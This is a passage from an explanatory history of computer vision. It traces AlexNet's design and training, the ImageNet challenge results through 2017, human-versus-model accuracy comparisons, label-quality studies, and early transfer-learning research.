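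Each of Krizhevsky's GTX 580 cards had 3 gigabytes of memory, too little for the network. The team put half of the filters on each card and let data cross between the cards only at certain layers. Filters in layer 3 take input from all of layer 2's maps, but filters in layers 2, 4 and 5 take input only from the maps on their own card, so a filter in layer 2 is 48 maps deep although layer 1 has 96. Compared with a one-card network that had half as many filters in every convolutional layer except the fifth, the split network's top-1 error was 1.7 points lower and its top-5 error 1.2 points lower. This comparison measured the benefit of a bigger network. It probably understates that benefit, since the one-card network was more than half the size of the split one.

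### Accuracy: normalization and pooling

Local response normalization divides each number in a map by a quantity that grows when nearby maps have large values at the same position:

b = a ÷ (2 + 0.0001 × S)^0.75

Here *a* is the original value and S is the sum of the squares of *a* and the values at the same position in four adjacent maps. Suppose *a* is 100. If the other four values are zero, S is 10,000 and the result is about 44. If all five are 100, S is 50,000 and the result is about 23. Normalization therefore shrinks a strong value less when its neighbours are weak. The team found that it reduced top-1 error by 1.4 points and top-5 error by 1.2. On CIFAR-10, it reduced a small network's error from 13% to 11%.

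Pooling summarises a map by keeping only the largest value in each small square, so a feature still registers if it moves by a pixel or two. Networks usually used 2 × 2 squares side by side. AlexNet used 3 × 3 squares spaced two pixels apart, so they overlapped. This reduced the top-1 error by 0.4 percentage points and the top-5 error by 0.3, the smallest effect the paper reports.

### Stretching 1.2 million labels

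Each of the 1.2 million training labels supplies at most about 10 bits, so together they supply at most about 12 million bits for AlexNet's 60 million weights. By this crude measure, AlexNet had less data for its size than LeCun's 1998 network would have had on Caltech 101. ImageNet was very large for its time but still too small for this network, which could have memorised much of its training set if two techniques had not prevented it.

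The first was data augmentation, making new training examples by altering old ones in ways that leave the label correct. Each time the program used a photograph, it cut a 224 × 224 square from a random position and flipped it left to right half the time. By the paper's count, the 32 × 32 positions and two orientations multiply the training set by 2,048, although the copies are very alike. The team reports no score without the crops, but says that overfitting would have forced them to use a much smaller network. At test time the program averaged its predictions over ten squares, the four corners and the centre with their mirror images, which lowered the top-5 error on the 2010 test set from 18.3% to 17.0%.

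The program also altered the colours of the training photographs. It found the main directions in which red, green and blue vary together across the training set, then shifted every pixel in a photograph by the same random amount along those directions. This imitates a change in lighting, which doesn't affect what the object is. The colour shifts reduced top-1 error by more than one percentage point.

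The second technique was dropout. At every training step the program set each neuron's output in layers 6 and 7 to zero with probability one half, so a different random half of the neurons took part each time. Because no particular neuron was sure to be present, each had to learn features that were useful in combination with many different sets of others. At test time all the neurons took part with their outputs halved, which approximates averaging the predictions of a very large number of smaller networks. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed. The paper gives no score without it either, and says only that without dropout the network "exhibits substantial overfitting".

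The team published no ImageNet measurements for the two techniques it describes as indispensable. The techniques it did measure each gained less than two points.

### The training run

The loss was the usual negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the labelled category, averaged over the training photographs. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 categories has a loss of ln 1,000, or about 6.9.

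The program processed 128 photographs at a time and computed *g*, the average slope of the loss for each weight *w*. It then updated the weight with

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg

w ← w + v

The learning rate ε sets the size of the steps. The 0.9v term, momentum, carries over most of the previous step, so the steps grow to about ten times their initial size if the slope stays the same for many steps, while slopes that keep changing sign largely cancel. The middle term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero. It normally guards against overfitting, but the team found that here it also reduced the error on the training set.

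ε began at 0.01. Krizhevsky divided it by ten whenever the error on the validation images stopped falling, which happened three times. Training went through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times, which comes to some 840,000 updates, and took five to six days.

*AlexNet and Learned Image Representations*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, estimates that training AlexNet took 6.5 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. A GTX 580 could do at most about 1.6 trillion a second, and a four-core processor of the time about 0.2 trillion. The processor would therefore have needed more than five weeks at top speed. Real programs run slower than that (the two GTX 580s took over twice their theoretical minimum time), so three months is probably a closer estimate. At that rate, Krizhevsky could have trained the network only about four times in the year he spent adjusting and retraining it.

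### 15.3% and what went into it

The winning figure of 15.3% belongs to seven networks whose predictions the team averaged. The AlexNet paper reports the steps along the way:

| Entry | Top-5 error in the 2012 challenge |
|---|---|
| One network | 18.2% (validation images) |
| Five networks averaged | 16.4% |
| One network pretrained on the larger ImageNet | 16.6% (validation images) |
| Seven networks averaged, two of them pretrained | 15.3% |
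| Runner-up, ISI | 26.2% |

The organisers kept the test labels secret, so the team could give only validation scores for networks it hadn't submitted. The team reported that validation and test scores differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The two pretrained networks had a sixth convolutional layer. The team trained them first on the entire autumn 2011 release of ImageNet, some 15 million photographs in 22,000 categories, and then on the challenge photographs.

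AlexNet's usual winning margin of nearly 11 points is therefore correct for the whole entry but overstates the lead of a single network. One network trained on the challenge data alone was 8 points ahead of the runner-up. Averaging five such networks added 1.8 points to the lead, and including two pretrained networks added another 1.1. The fairest comparison is probably 16.4% against 26.2%, since ISI also averaged several classifiers and had no extra data. Russakovsky and colleagues list 16.4% as the team's score for that reason. SuperVision also won the task of drawing a box around the object, with 34.2% error against 50.0% for the runner-up, Oxford's VGG group, even though SuperVision's method for placing the box was cruder.

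The team did most of its experiments on the 2010 version of the challenge because the organisers had published that year's test labels. A single network had a top-1 error of 37.5% and a top-5 error of 17.0%. The 2010 winner had a top-5 error of 28.2%, and a later system using Fisher vectors had reduced that to 25.7%, the best published result before AlexNet. Public test labels make it easier to tune a system to the test, even unintentionally, but the team's lead over its competitors was about as large in the 2012 challenge, where the test labels were secret.

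The team also searched the training set for the pictures most similar to a handful of test photographs, comparing them by the 4,096 numbers that layer 7 computes for each picture. The matches generally showed the same kind of thing as the test photograph, including dogs and elephants in quite different poses, even though their pixels were not similar. The hand-designed features were also meant to capture this kind of similarity, but AlexNet learned to do it by gradient descent from category labels.

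### Data, hardware or design

People who explain AlexNet's success tend to credit whichever ingredient they worked on. Sutskever and ImageNet's makers credited the large labelled dataset. Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, had built a similar network a year earlier, credits fast GPU code. Readers of the AlexNet paper often credited ReLUs and dropout.

Schmidhuber's case is worth considering because the Toronto team was not the first to train convolutional networks on GPUs. Raschka's *What are the first successful convolutional neural networks trained on a GPU?* traces the practice to 2006. Scherer, Schulz and Behnke reported a speed-up of two orders of magnitude in *Accelerating large-scale convolutional neural networks with parallel graphics multiprocessors*. In Lugano, Dan Cireşan had been writing GPU code since 2008. He told NVIDIA's *CUDA Spotlight* that no library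 at the time could handle convolutional networks, so he wrote everything himself.

The result was the network now called DanNet, which Cireşan, Meier and colleagues described in January 2011 in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*. It had convolutional layers, max-pooling and a final fully connected layer. They trained it on GTX 480 and GTX 580 graphics cards with labels alone, though many researchers still believed that deep networks needed layer-by-layer pretraining first. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the error fell from 1.02% with two hidden layers to 0.35% with seven, and the deeper networks needed fewer passes through the data.

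DanNet won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and the detection of dividing cells in breast tissue. It beat human readers in the traffic-sign contest. In *2011*, an essay for the network's tenth anniversary, Schmidhuber (2021) argues that ReLUs and dropout helped AlexNet but weren't necessary, and that the only thing that mattered then was making known methods run much faster on GPUs. He also objects that the Toronto paper credits neither Fukushima's use of rectified units in 1969 nor a 1990 forerunner of dropout. He is an interested party, but the contest wins are on the record, and Hsu's account for the museum includes them.

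Some results support him. On CIFAR-10, the Toronto team's small network with ReLUs and normalization had an error of 11%. DanNet's error was 19.5% in early 2011, but Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber reduced it to about 11% by averaging several networks, as reported in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012). The two laboratories were therefore roughly level on small images some months before the ImageNet result.

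The Lugano group had not trained on ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, about 51 million pixels in all, while AlexNet's training set, at 224 × 224, had about 60 billion. Cireşan and colleagues had seen the effect of too little variety on NORB, a dataset of toy photographs with only five different objects in each category for training. Their network fitted these within a few passes and did poorly on new objects, with an error of 7.9%. Adding a fixed, hand-designed filter that picks out contrast halved the error to 3.9%, but the same kind of filter made little or no difference on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They attributed this to NORB's lack of variety, which suggests that a network needs less hand design when its training examples are more varied.

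Unlike the rest of the 2012 field, AlexNet learned its features through training, so they could make use of the data. ImageNet's labels can't explain why it beat the other entries, because every team had them. Teams using hand-designed features had worked with more than a million labelled photographs for three years, and their error was still around 26%. GPUs alone don't explain it either, since the University of Amsterdam's team had trained its support vector machine on one in 2011 and still had 31% error.

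Much of the disagreement comes from comparing AlexNet with different things. Next to its rivals in 2012, it was the design that set it apart. Next to LeCun's networks of the 1990s, which had nearly the same design, the difference was data and computing power. Next to DanNet it was mostly the data, with some credit to dropout and random crops for making a network with 60 million weights trainable on it. The individual tricks come out as the weakest candidate. The improvements that the paper measured add up to less than three points of top-5 error, against a lead of eight for a single network. (Adding them up is rough, since each gain might change if the others were absent, and the figure leaves out ReLUs, crops and dropout.)

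The team wrote that their experiments suggested the results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available". One of their workshop slides read "More data = good". They had some evidence for this. On an older release of ImageNet, with 8.9 million photographs in 10,184 categories, a version of AlexNet with an extra layer had a top-1 error of 67.4%, against 78.1% for the best published system. Pretraining on the 15 million photographs had reduced a single network's error in the challenge from 18.2% to 16.6%. The gain was modest for twelve times as many pictures, although those pictures were spread over 22,000 categories, most of which the challenge did not test.

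### How fast the field converted

Krizhevsky presented the network at a workshop in Florence in October 2012. According to Hsu, the veteran computer vision researchers there weren't convinced, but LeCun, who was in the audience, called it a turning point.

Teams in the challenge quickly adopted deep networks. In 2012, one of the six teams entered one. In 2013 there were 24 teams, more than in the previous three years combined, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that the vast majority used deep convolutional networks. Eight teams had a lower error than SuperVision's 15.3%, including Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone. By 2014 almost every team used convolutional networks. The VGG group, which had come second in the 2012 localization task with SIFT and Fisher vectors, won that task in 2014 with a network of up to 19 layers. Hsu, who gives no counts, describes a similar shift in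 publishing, from almost no leading computer vision papers using neural networks before AlexNet to almost all of them afterwards. Google soon bought DNNresearch, the company that SuperVision's three members had formed.

It is less obvious why this result persuaded people when DanNet's four wins had not. Hinton's students had already had their first successes with GPU-trained networks in speech recognition. Matthew Zeiler, a winner of the 2013 challenge, remembers those results as very promising but says that they "didn't take off publicly as much as that ImageNet win did". Dotan and Milli (2020) quote him in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* and argue that researchers saw success on ImageNet, with its far greater size and range of categories, as a sign of success elsewhere. Sutskever thought that anyone who did really well on ImageNet could solve image recognition. A 2019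 paper that Dotan and Milli cite pointed out that nobody had systematically tested the assumption that models which do better on ImageNet do better on other vision tasks.

They also argue that the win changed how researchers measured progress as well as the method they used. Deep networks do best with a lot of data and computing power, while support vector machines can often do better on small datasets. By agreeing to measure progress where data and computing power were plentiful, researchers favoured deep networks. This fits the trend in computing power used to train leading neural networks, which doubled about every two years until 2012 and about every three and a half months afterwards.

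The argument that the shift was a choice of values is persuasive for the years after 2012, once results came to depend on budgets that only a few companies had. It is less persuasive for the 2012 contest itself. The organisers had chosen the data before any deep network entered, the rivals had the same photographs, and AlexNet was trained on two gaming cards that sold for about $500 each, which any of the other laboratories could have bought.

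### The source code

The Toronto team published its GPU library in 2012, and programmers have since written many versions of AlexNet from the paper's description. Most programs called AlexNet are such recreations, and researchers still find new uses for some of them. In 2023, a group at OpenAI used one as a deliberately weak teacher for a stronger model.

The original code was harder to get. Hsu, a curator at the Computer History Museum in California, wrote to Krizhevsky in 2020 to ask whether the museum could release it. Krizhevsky referred him to Hinton, who was then at Google, which had owned the code since buying DNNresearch. Negotiations took five years, partly because there were many versions and Google's staff had to help work out which one to publish. The museum released the 2012 code on 20 March 2025, and its *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) includes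 a statement from Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, welcoming the release. By then, Hsu notes, the AlexNet paper had more than 172,000 citations.

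## 2013 to 2017: falling error rates and the comparison with people

Clarifai, Matthew Zeiler's company, won the 2013 challenge with an average of several large convolutional networks. It chose their designs by visualising what the layers of such networks respond to. Its top-5 error was 11.7%, against 16.4% for AlexNet without extra data.

The error fell every year after that until the contest ended in 2017. Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) give the results in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*, the organisers' slides for the final workshop:

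| Year | Winner of the classification task | Top-5 error | Entries to the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | ResNet (Microsoft) | 3.57% | 157 |
| 2016 | Trimps-Soushen (a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security) | 2.99% | 172 |
| 2017 | WMW (the company Momenta and the University of Oxford) | 2.25% | 115 |

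The institute that won in 2016 had entered in 2013 with an error of 26.2%, about the level of the best hand-designed system.

GoogLeNet ran filters of several sizes side by side on the same feature maps. Extra layers cut the number of maps before the larger filters, so Google could make the network deeper and wider with little extra computation. VGG, the runner-up with 7.3% error, used a plain design of small filters and showed how much depth alone could reduce error.

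ResNet, short for residual network, had 152 layers. Its designers added skip connections, which carry a block's input *x* around the block and add it to the output. The block then computes *x* + F(*x*) and has to learn only the change, F(*x*). If no change is useful, it can learn to make F(*x*) zero. The additions also let the correction signal travel back through the network without fading. *Squeeze and Excitation Networks* (2018), which describes the 2017 winner, credits skip connections with making much deeper networks effective.

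Most of these scores come from groups of networks. In *Building a deeper understanding of images*, Google Research says it entered GoogLeNet both alone and as an average of up to seven models. The best single ResNet had an error of 4.49% on the validation images, nearly one percentage point higher than the winning entry's error.

By 2017 the differences between teams were very small. The winner beat the second team by 0.23 percentage points, or about 230 of the 100,000 test photographs. The organisers had estimated that 0.3% of the test labels were wrong, or about 300 photographs. Li and Deng announced that year that the contest would move to Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions.

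### One student against GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet's 6.7% error rate was hard to interpret without knowing how well a person would do. Andrej Karpathy, a graduate student who shared an office with the organisers at Stanford, decided to find out. In *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy (2014) explains why the human error rate isn't 0%, even though people supplied the labels. The workers had answered a yes-or-no question about one category at a time, while the contest required choosing among 1,000 categories.

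He built a web page that showed a test photograph beside the full list of categories. The list grouped related categories together and gave 13 example pictures from the training set for each. The user could scroll through the list or search it, then clicked on five categories, the same number of guesses the programs had.

Labelling images with ImageNet's 1,000 categories was too hard for almost everyone. Karpathy considered hiring Mechanical Turk workers, then undergraduates, and then held a labelling party for experienced members of the laboratory. He also tried using GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, but people still overlooked categories, and their error rates reached 13% to 15%. He then trained himself on 500 validation images and labelled 1,500 test images at about one a minute, which comes to about 25 hours.

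Andrej Karpathy's top-5 error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. He was one of two expert annotators in the experiment, which Russakovsky and colleagues published in their account of the challenge. The second annotator practised on only 100 images, then labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, against 5.8% for GoogLeNet on that sample. In about half of those errors, the annotator had not considered the correct category.

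The counts behind Karpathy's score are more informative than the percentages:

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy right | 1,352 | 72 |
| Karpathy wrong | 46 | 30 |

The organisers compared the two error rates as if they came from separate samples and found a one-sided p-value of 0.022, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, a lead this large would occur about 2% of the time. Because both labelled the same photographs, a better comparison uses only the 118 that just one of them got right. Karpathy got 72 of those and GoogLeNet 46, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. He was therefore probably better than GoogLeNet at this test, though this doesn't show how other people would do.

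The table also shows that some photographs were hard for both Karpathy and GoogLeNet. Both failed on 30 images, while about five would be expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Either the pictures themselves were difficult or their labels were hard for anyone to guess.

Both annotators labelled 204 of the images. Both were right on 174, only Karpathy on 19, only the second annotator on 6, and neither on 5. If an image counts as correct when either annotator got it right, their combined error is 2.4%, compared with 4.9% for GoogLeNet. Russakovsky and colleagues took this as a hint that people's errors are not strongly correlated and that a group of people could do much better than one.

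As the organisers say, the 2.4% is optimistic, because it assumes that the two annotators would always know whose answer to trust. The annotators' errors also overlapped more than the organisers' reading suggests. The second annotator missed 5 of the 11 images that Karpathy missed, but only 19 of the 193 that he got right. These numbers are small, however, and the organisers thought that the label itself was wrong in two of the five shared failures. Under the same optimistic assumption, combining Karpathy with GoogLeNet would leave 30 failures in 1,500 images, or 2.0%.

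### Different mistakes

Karpathy and the organisers went through his 76 errors and GoogLeNet's 102 by hand. Their main causes were:

| Cause of the error | Karpathy | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine distinctions, such as dog breeds | 28 | 7 |
| Forgetting that a category was on the list | 18 | – |
| Too few example pictures of the category | 4 | – |
| Several listed objects in one photograph | 12 | 24 |
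| Small or thin object | 0 | 22 |
| Photograph altered with a colour filter | 0 | 13 |
| Drawing, toy, statue or other abstract form | 0 | 6 |

The few wrong labels in the sample raised the human and machine error rates by roughly the same amount. The remaining errors involved unusual images, such as extreme close-ups, rotated pictures and a plain container identifiable as face powder only by its printed name.

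The errors in the second and third rows came more from memory and preparation than from sight. Karpathy usually recognised a forgotten category as soon as somebody pointed it out. He could also wrongly rule out "Kelpie" for a brown dog if all 13 example Kelpies were black. GoogLeNet had trained on roughly a thousand pictures of each category and always gave every category a score, so it could not leave one out.

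GoogLeNet's typical failures were on things people find easy, such as sunglasses on a standing person or an ant on the stem of a flower. It also failed on a robotic scorpion in a 3D rendering and on the shadow of a child on a swing. A person can work out that a few barely visible feathers near someone's hand are probably a quill, because people know how others hold quills.

Other networks had similar strengths. Russakovsky and colleagues took the best accuracy that any entry from 2012 to 2014 achieved in each category. The average was 97.0% for natural things and 92.8% for man-made ones, whereas people found the animals hardest. Accuracy was 100% in 121 categories and as low as 59% in the hardest, which included "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant".

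### The announcements of 2015

In February 2015 a Microsoft team in Beijing reported a top-5 error of 4.94%, in a paper whose title included the words "Surpassing Human-Level Performance". The team had let each rectified unit learn its own slope for negative sums, and had found a way to set the starting weights so that networks of 30 layers would train. Baidu had recently reported 5.33%. Google soon followed with 4.8%, using batch normalization, which rescales the inputs to each layer during training. Google also claimed to have beaten human raters. Both claims used Karpathy's 5.1% as the human error rate.

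The Microsoft result was too close to Karpathy's to show which was more accurate. An error rate measured on 1,500 images has a margin of about 1.1 points either way, so his true rate on photographs of this kind was probably between 4.0% and 6.2%. The gap between him and the Microsoft model, at 4.94%, was about two photographs in 1,500. ResNet, at 3.57%, was the first winning entry in the challenge to fall below that range, and the organisers announced it on 10 December 2015, according to ImageNet's website (2015). This may be why the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) calls ResNet the first to beat the human figure, though Microsoft's own earlier system had already scored slightly below Karpathy's measured rate.

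The textbook also says that "a trained human" makes about 5% errors on the task, a generalization from one student's score. Karpathy objected to this use of his result when the first claims appeared. "Human accuracy is not a point," he wrote. "It lives on a tradeoff curve." More effort and expertise lower the error rate, and his score was one point on that curve.

Other estimates of human error differ widely from Karpathy's. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the research group AI Impacts had five untrained people use Karpathy's page with no time limit. Their error rates ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. They were not a random sample, but AlexNet, with an error rate of 15.3%, had probably already passed the typical beginner in 2012. Karpathy looked at which of his own errors seemed fixable and guessed that a group of very dedicated experts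 might reach 3%, with 2% as an optimistic limit. By that estimate, the winning entry of 2017 was about as good as the best possible human team, though nobody has tested such a team.

Microsoft's researchers were more cautious about their result than their paper's title suggests. The company's announcement, *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone* (Eckel), quotes their warning that the result "does not indicate that machine vision outperforms human vision on object recognition in general". Jian Sun, the team's senior member, explained that computers sometimes confused a sheep with a cow, which people never do, but were better than people at telling breeds of sheep apart.

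It isn't obvious what it means for a model to beat a person when people supplied the answers. Dog breeds are the clearest case. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, by Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), points out that the breed labels come from Flickr descriptions, which the dog's owner often wrote. When GoogLeNet named a breed that Karpathy could not, its answer matched that of somebody who probably knew. GoogLeNet therefore had an advantage over Karpathy and the workers, but not over the owner.

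In crowded photographs, good eyesight doesn't tell a viewer which object the label names. Shankar and colleagues show a photograph labeled "picket fence" with a bride and groom in the foreground, where a viewer's five answers could just as well be "groom", "bow tie", "suit", "gown" and "hoopskirt". A network trained on 1.2 million pictures from the same searches can learn which things in a scene tend to supply the label. A person with 13 examples per category has much less chance to learn this. Knowing dog breeds and knowing the dataset both lower top-5 error, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

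### Five people and a better answer key

Shankar and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, which counted an answer as correct if it named anything on the list that was in the photograph. They collected the first guesses of 72 models, published from 2012 to 2018, on 40,683 test images. Three of the researchers spent three months marking each of the 182,597 distinct guesses as right or wrong. Of the original validation images, 18.2% had more than one correct answer.

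Each participant had one guess per image, not five. Five guesses make some distinctions trivial, because a program can name all five kinds of turtle on the list. A model's multi-label accuracy, measured with one guess, was typically about 9 points higher than its top-1 accuracy and 7 points lower than its top-5 accuracy.

All five human labellers were authors of the paper. They trained on a set of 3,000 images, with practice tasks on dogs, monkeys, insects and other difficult groups, and wrote a 400-page guide to the categories. A dog-show judge with 20 years' experience helped with the hardest breeds. Each labeller then labelled 2,000 images over 28 days, half from the original validation set and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set that some of the paper's authors had built by following ImageNet's procedure as closely as they could.

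| | Original images | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a 50-layer residual network) | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes (pretrained on a billion Instagram pictures) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Human A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Human B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Human C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Human D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Human E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

By this measure the claims of 2015 were premature. Shankar and colleagues found that all five people scored 3 to 9 points higher than the models of early 2015. Only the newest models in 2020 matched the best person, and only on the original images. The people did equally well on both sets, while the models scored 5 to 8 points lower on the new one.

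The people also made different mistakes from the models, much as Karpathy had. On the 590 categories of inanimate objects, the best person was over 99% accurate on both sets, while the best model reached 95% on the original images and 89% on the new ones. Human errors were concentrated in the animal categories, especially dogs.

This test favoured people in some ways. The labellers reviewed the new answers that came up during the evaluation, so they partly set the standard they were scored against. Three of them had seen the test images before, though they took a six-month break to forget them. That can't explain the top score, because E, who achieved it, had not seen the images. A more serious limit is that the labellers were five motivated researchers who had spent months on ImageNet, so they were no more typical of people than Karpathy was. Their results are good evidence of what people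 can do with training, which is the more useful comparison for judging whether the models still had something to learn.

In a second experiment from 2020, reported in *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, ordinary annotators on average rated the best models' predictions almost as highly as ImageNet's own labels. Blatant mistakes had also declined faster than the rise in accuracy could explain. But non-experts can't tell one terrier from another very well, so their ratings show that the models' answers looked reasonable on the whole, not that they were right.

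### Accuracy in 2026

Models caught up with Shankar's best labeller within about two years, passing 97% on multi-label accuracy. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers still use top-1 accuracy against the original labels more than any other measure. The best models were already near 90% on it in 2020, which left little to gain. Volkov and colleagues find that about 12% of the original validation labels are wrong, so a viewer who named only what was really in the photographs could score at most about 88%, and a higher score requires agreeing with some of the wrong labels.

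Volkov and colleagues found that correcting the labels raised the accuracy of models trained on category labels by at most 1.2%, but raised that of multimodal large language models, which take images as input and answer in free text, by 5% to 6%. The most likely reason is that the first group had learned patterns peculiar to the dataset along with its categories, which had raised their scores under the old labels.

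Models still score low on harder tests, though the scores are difficult to interpret. ImageNet-Hard collects difficult pictures from ImageNet and related test sets, and the best of 103 models matches only 42.5% of its original labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that 42% to 48% of the five most accurate models' errors on ImageNet-Hard are on images whose labels are wrong or in question.

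## 2013 to 2019: reusing ImageNet networks and training on more labels

Most vision tasks have far fewer labelled photographs than ImageNet's 1.2 million. A group that wants to tell bird species apart may have a few thousand, which a network with 60 million weights could memorise. From 2013, researchers addressed this by training a network on ImageNet, removing the last layer, which produces the 1,000 category scores, and reusing the rest. In AlexNet, the remaining layers turn any photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a small classifier can learn to sort birds, rooms or other subjects from those numbers.

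Nobody knew in advance how well reusing these networks would work, because training had shaped their features to separate 1,000 particular categories and could have discarded information that didn't help with those.

### Simple classifiers on borrowed features

*DeCAF* (Donahue, Jia and colleagues, 2013) trained a copy of AlexNet on the challenge photographs, then trained linear probes on the output of layer 6 or 7. On Caltech 101, with 30 training pictures per category, the probes reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier system, which combined five hand-designed features. SUN-397 was further from what the network had learned, since its categories are places such as "abbey", "diner" and "stadium". There the probes reached 40.9%, compared with 38.0% for the best earlier system.

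An existing program for identifying bird species, which located each bird's parts and described them with hand-designed features, was 51.0% accurate. When Donahue and colleagues replaced only those features with the network's, accuracy rose to 65.0%. The network's features also worked better when the camera changed. A classifier trained on product pictures from Amazon's website and tested on webcam pictures was 52% accurate with the network's features and 11% accurate with SURF, a hand-designed descriptor.

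Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014), in *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, repeated the exercise with OverFeat, the network that had won the localization task in the 2013 challenge. They again used a linear classifier on 4,096 numbers:

| Task | Best earlier system without a deep network | OverFeat features | With altered copies of the training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes (67 kinds) | 64.0% | 58.4% | 69.0% |
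| Birds (200 species) | 56.8% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| Flowers (102 kinds) | 80.7% | 74.7% | 86.8% |

The plain features lost all three of these contests. But they won at naming objects in PASCAL VOC, the task most like ImageNet's, and on average they beat specialised methods at recognising the attributes of people in photographs. Adding cropped and rotated copies of the training pictures and a simple rescaling of the features was enough to win the three lost contests too. The strongest rival on indoor scenes took weeks to select and train its detectors, while OverFeat's features were a free download. Razavian and colleagues told other researchers to compare any new recognition method with this baseline.

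### Finding objects: R-CNN

At the 2012 workshop, researchers argued about whether AlexNet's success would carry over to object detection, where a program must draw a box around every object as well as name it. Progress on PASCAL VOC's detection task had been slow since 2010, and the dataset was too small to train a large network. Researchers usually dealt with small datasets by pretraining without labels, but Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) pretrained on ImageNet's labels in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*.

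Their system, R-CNN, proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object of any kind. It stretches each region to 227 × 227 pixels and runs it through a copy of AlexNet, which outputs 4,096 numbers. A separate linear classifier for each category then scores the region from those numbers. Finally, R-CNN drops any region that overlaps too much with a higher-scoring one.

The usual score for detection is mean average precision. For each category, the program ranks its boxes by confidence, and the score averages the share of correct boxes as the program works down the list and finds more of the objects. R-CNN scored 53.7% on the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, compared with 35.1% for a system that used SIFT features on the same proposed regions.

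Part of this gain came from fine-tuning. Girshick and colleagues replaced the 1,000-category layer with one for PASCAL's 20 categories plus "background", then continued gradient descent on the proposed regions at a tenth of the original learning rate. This raised the best score on the 2007 version of PASCAL from 46.2% to 54.2%. Fine-tuning added 3 points when the classifiers used the last convolutional layer's output and nearly 10 when they used layer 7's, which suggests that the convolutional layers had learned general features and the later layers had learned features more specific to ImageNet's categories.

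### Which layers transfer

In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues measured, layer by layer, how well features learned on one set of categories work on another. They randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 categories into halves A and B, each with about 645,000 photographs, and trained a copy of AlexNet on each half. Then they copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new upper layers on B. If the new network did as well as one trained entirely on B, the copied layers must have been general rather than specific to A.

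Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. The team found two reasons for the loss. As a control, they copied layers from the B network and retrained the rest on B. This also reduced accuracy, mostly at layers 4 and 5, because neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training and the new upper layers could not recover that arrangement by themselves. The loss was mainly due to features specific to A's categories only at layers 6 and 7.

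Features also transferred less well when the two tasks were less similar. When the team split the classes at random, both halves included dogs and cats, and a network that kept all seven transferred layers lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy. When they put man-made objects in one half and natural things in the other, the loss was about 25 points. Even then, transferred features worked far better than random weights. Networks with three or more random layers performed close to chance.

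The last experiment let the copied layers keep learning on B. These networks beat the ones trained only on B by 1.6 points on average, and by 2.1 for those that started with at least five copied layers. Extra training time can't explain this, because networks that started from B's own layers trained for just as long and did not improve. Training on A first helped even though B had 645,000 labelled photographs.

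### How much the labels contributed

By 2016, the usual explanations for ImageNet's usefulness were its size, its number of categories and the difficulty of its fine distinctions. Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016), in *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, tested them by pretraining AlexNet on reduced versions of the dataset and then fine-tuning it on other tasks:

| Pretraining | PASCAL detection (mean average precision) | SUN scenes (accuracy) |
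|---|---|---|
| None (random starting weights) | 41.3 | 35.7 |
| All of ImageNet-1k | 58.3 | 52.2 |
| All the photographs, 127 broad categories | 55.5 | 48.7 |
| 1,000 categories, 500 photographs each | 57.0 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 categories, 125 photographs each | 49.8 | 42.3 |

The gains are approximate because the figures for no pretraining come from other teams' papers. Pretraining on half the photographs gave over 90% of the gain in detection, and pretraining on a tenth gave about half of it. Cutting the labels to 127 broad categories kept more than three-quarters of the gain on both tasks. Removing all 229 categories that also appear in PASCAL VOC hardly changed the detection score (57.8).

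So a network could be useful for other tasks without being trained to distinguish dog breeds, or even being trained on the objects it would later detect. Huh and colleagues also tested whether a network trained on the 127 broad categories could tell the fine ones apart. For each test photograph, they used the network's features to find the most similar photographs and checked whether they belonged to the same fine category. Accuracy was only about 15% lower than for a network trained directly on the fine labels. A network trained only with the label "monkey" could therefore place macaques near other macaques.

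A network's features can contain distinctions that no labeller drew, though a person must still attach a name such as "macaque" to each group. Huh and colleagues cautioned that their results might not generalize, because they tested only AlexNet, and PASCAL VOC and SUN may be too similar to ImageNet to be a hard test of general features.

### Does a better ImageNet score mean a better network?

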